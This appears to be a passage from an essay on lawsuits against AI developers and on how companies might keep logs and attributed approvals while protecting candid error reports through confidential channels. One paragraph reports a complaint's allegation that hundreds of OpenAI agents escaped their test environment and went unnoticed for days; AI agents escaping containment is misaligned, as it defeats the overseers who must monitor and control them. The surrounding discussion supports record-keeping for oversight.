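Executives who speak openly about AI's dangers have found that others can use their words against them. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

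The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the defendant companies' own warnings and says they "have been frank". It cites a 2015 essay in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. It also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%, and a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

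Two months earlier, chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for nearly the opposite reason, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Executives may therefore face a lawsuit whether they warn of disaster and continue developing AI or propose to slow down.

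Neither case shows that anyone has become guarded. The executives chose to speak in public, so the cases concern the consequences of candour rather than the effect of being recorded. Investors may also sue a company that stays silent about a serious risk in its stock-market filing. The plaintiffs in the November case would also argue, reasonably, that a company should answer for continuing with something it calls dangerous.

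Still, a lawsuit takes time and money even if it fails, and Schauer thought such burdens would keep people from saying lawful things. Altman's remark was eleven years old when it appeared in the complaint. An engineer who reads the case may decide to keep her own doubts out of the company chat, where lawyers could find them. Anthropic's supporters made a related prediction in a statement quoted by PC Gamer's *Anthropic is suing the US government for blacklisting it*, warning that the government's decision to blacklist the company would "chill open deliberation in our field". They were arguing one side of a legal dispute, so their statement is weak evidence that any researcher kept quiet.

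### The case for keeping names and logs

If a company hid names or deleted logs to protect candour, it could not retrain an operator who keeps approving bad outputs or find a rater who clicks at random. Protection meant for honest staff could also shield someone who leaked data or sabotaged a test.

Storing data only briefly also makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic gave this reason when it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days. The November complaint alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026 and that the company discovered this only days later. If OpenAI had deleted its logs every night, investigators would have known as little about the agents as the NTSB knew about the Air Canada crew's conversation.

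A log of what an AI agent did doesn't reveal anyone's private opinions, so a company can keep it for years without making its staff less candid. Keeping records conflicts with candor only when the records show what people said and decided.

A common proposal is to keep decisions attributed but send opinions and error reports through a protected channel. Imagine an operator who lets an agent change a live database. The log records her name, the time and the request she approved. The next day she realises she mistook it for a test database because the approval screen cuts off long names, and she reports this in confidence. The company can fix the screen without learning who made the mistake, and an auditor can still use the log to find out who approved the change.

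Aviation and medicine show that this division can work. A pilot's report to NASA does not erase the flight data, and the FAA may still use other evidence to establish that she broke a rule. The waiver also excludes deliberate violations and people who have recently broken the rules, which addresses part of the objection.

The division is sometimes harder to apply to AI supervisors. If only three people tested a model, for example, confidentiality gives them little protection because their manager can guess who wrote a report. An outside body could delay such reports and combine them with others, but a dangerous fault might then go unrepaired for longer.

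The company is also both regulator and employer. An internal channel run by the department that renews testers' contracts would resemble the FAA's 1975 programme, before NASA took over. A channel run by an independent organisation would be more credible, as long as the company could not demand the names of people who report.

A rating doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is both the rater's opinion and the work she is paid for, and the company needs to know whether she does that work properly. An outside firm could keep the list that links raters to code numbers, check their consistency, pay them, and send the company only the coded choices. In Prat's model, observed experts stay honest because later outcomes can prove them right or wrong. No later outcome can do that for a preference, so the company would lose little by not knowing who made each choice.

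An objection to a launch is harder to handle confidentially. If an engineer sends it through a confidential channel, her colleagues can't question her about it, and after an accident the company might deny that anyone had warned it. The channel could keep the text and date of the objection without her name, and require the executive in charge to give a signed written answer. That would leave a record of who ignored the warning, but it would not replace arguing about the objection in the meeting.

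A company can promise its staff that nobody will use their reports against them, but that promise doesn't bind a court. ChatGPT users learned this when a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats they had deleted. A company could destroy the original reports on a fixed schedule, as NASA does, but it would have to stop once it expected a lawsuit over them. Laws limit courts' access to cockpit recordings and hospital safety reports. Without a similar law for AI, a company facing a suit like the one filed in November might have to hand over the reports it had promised to protect.
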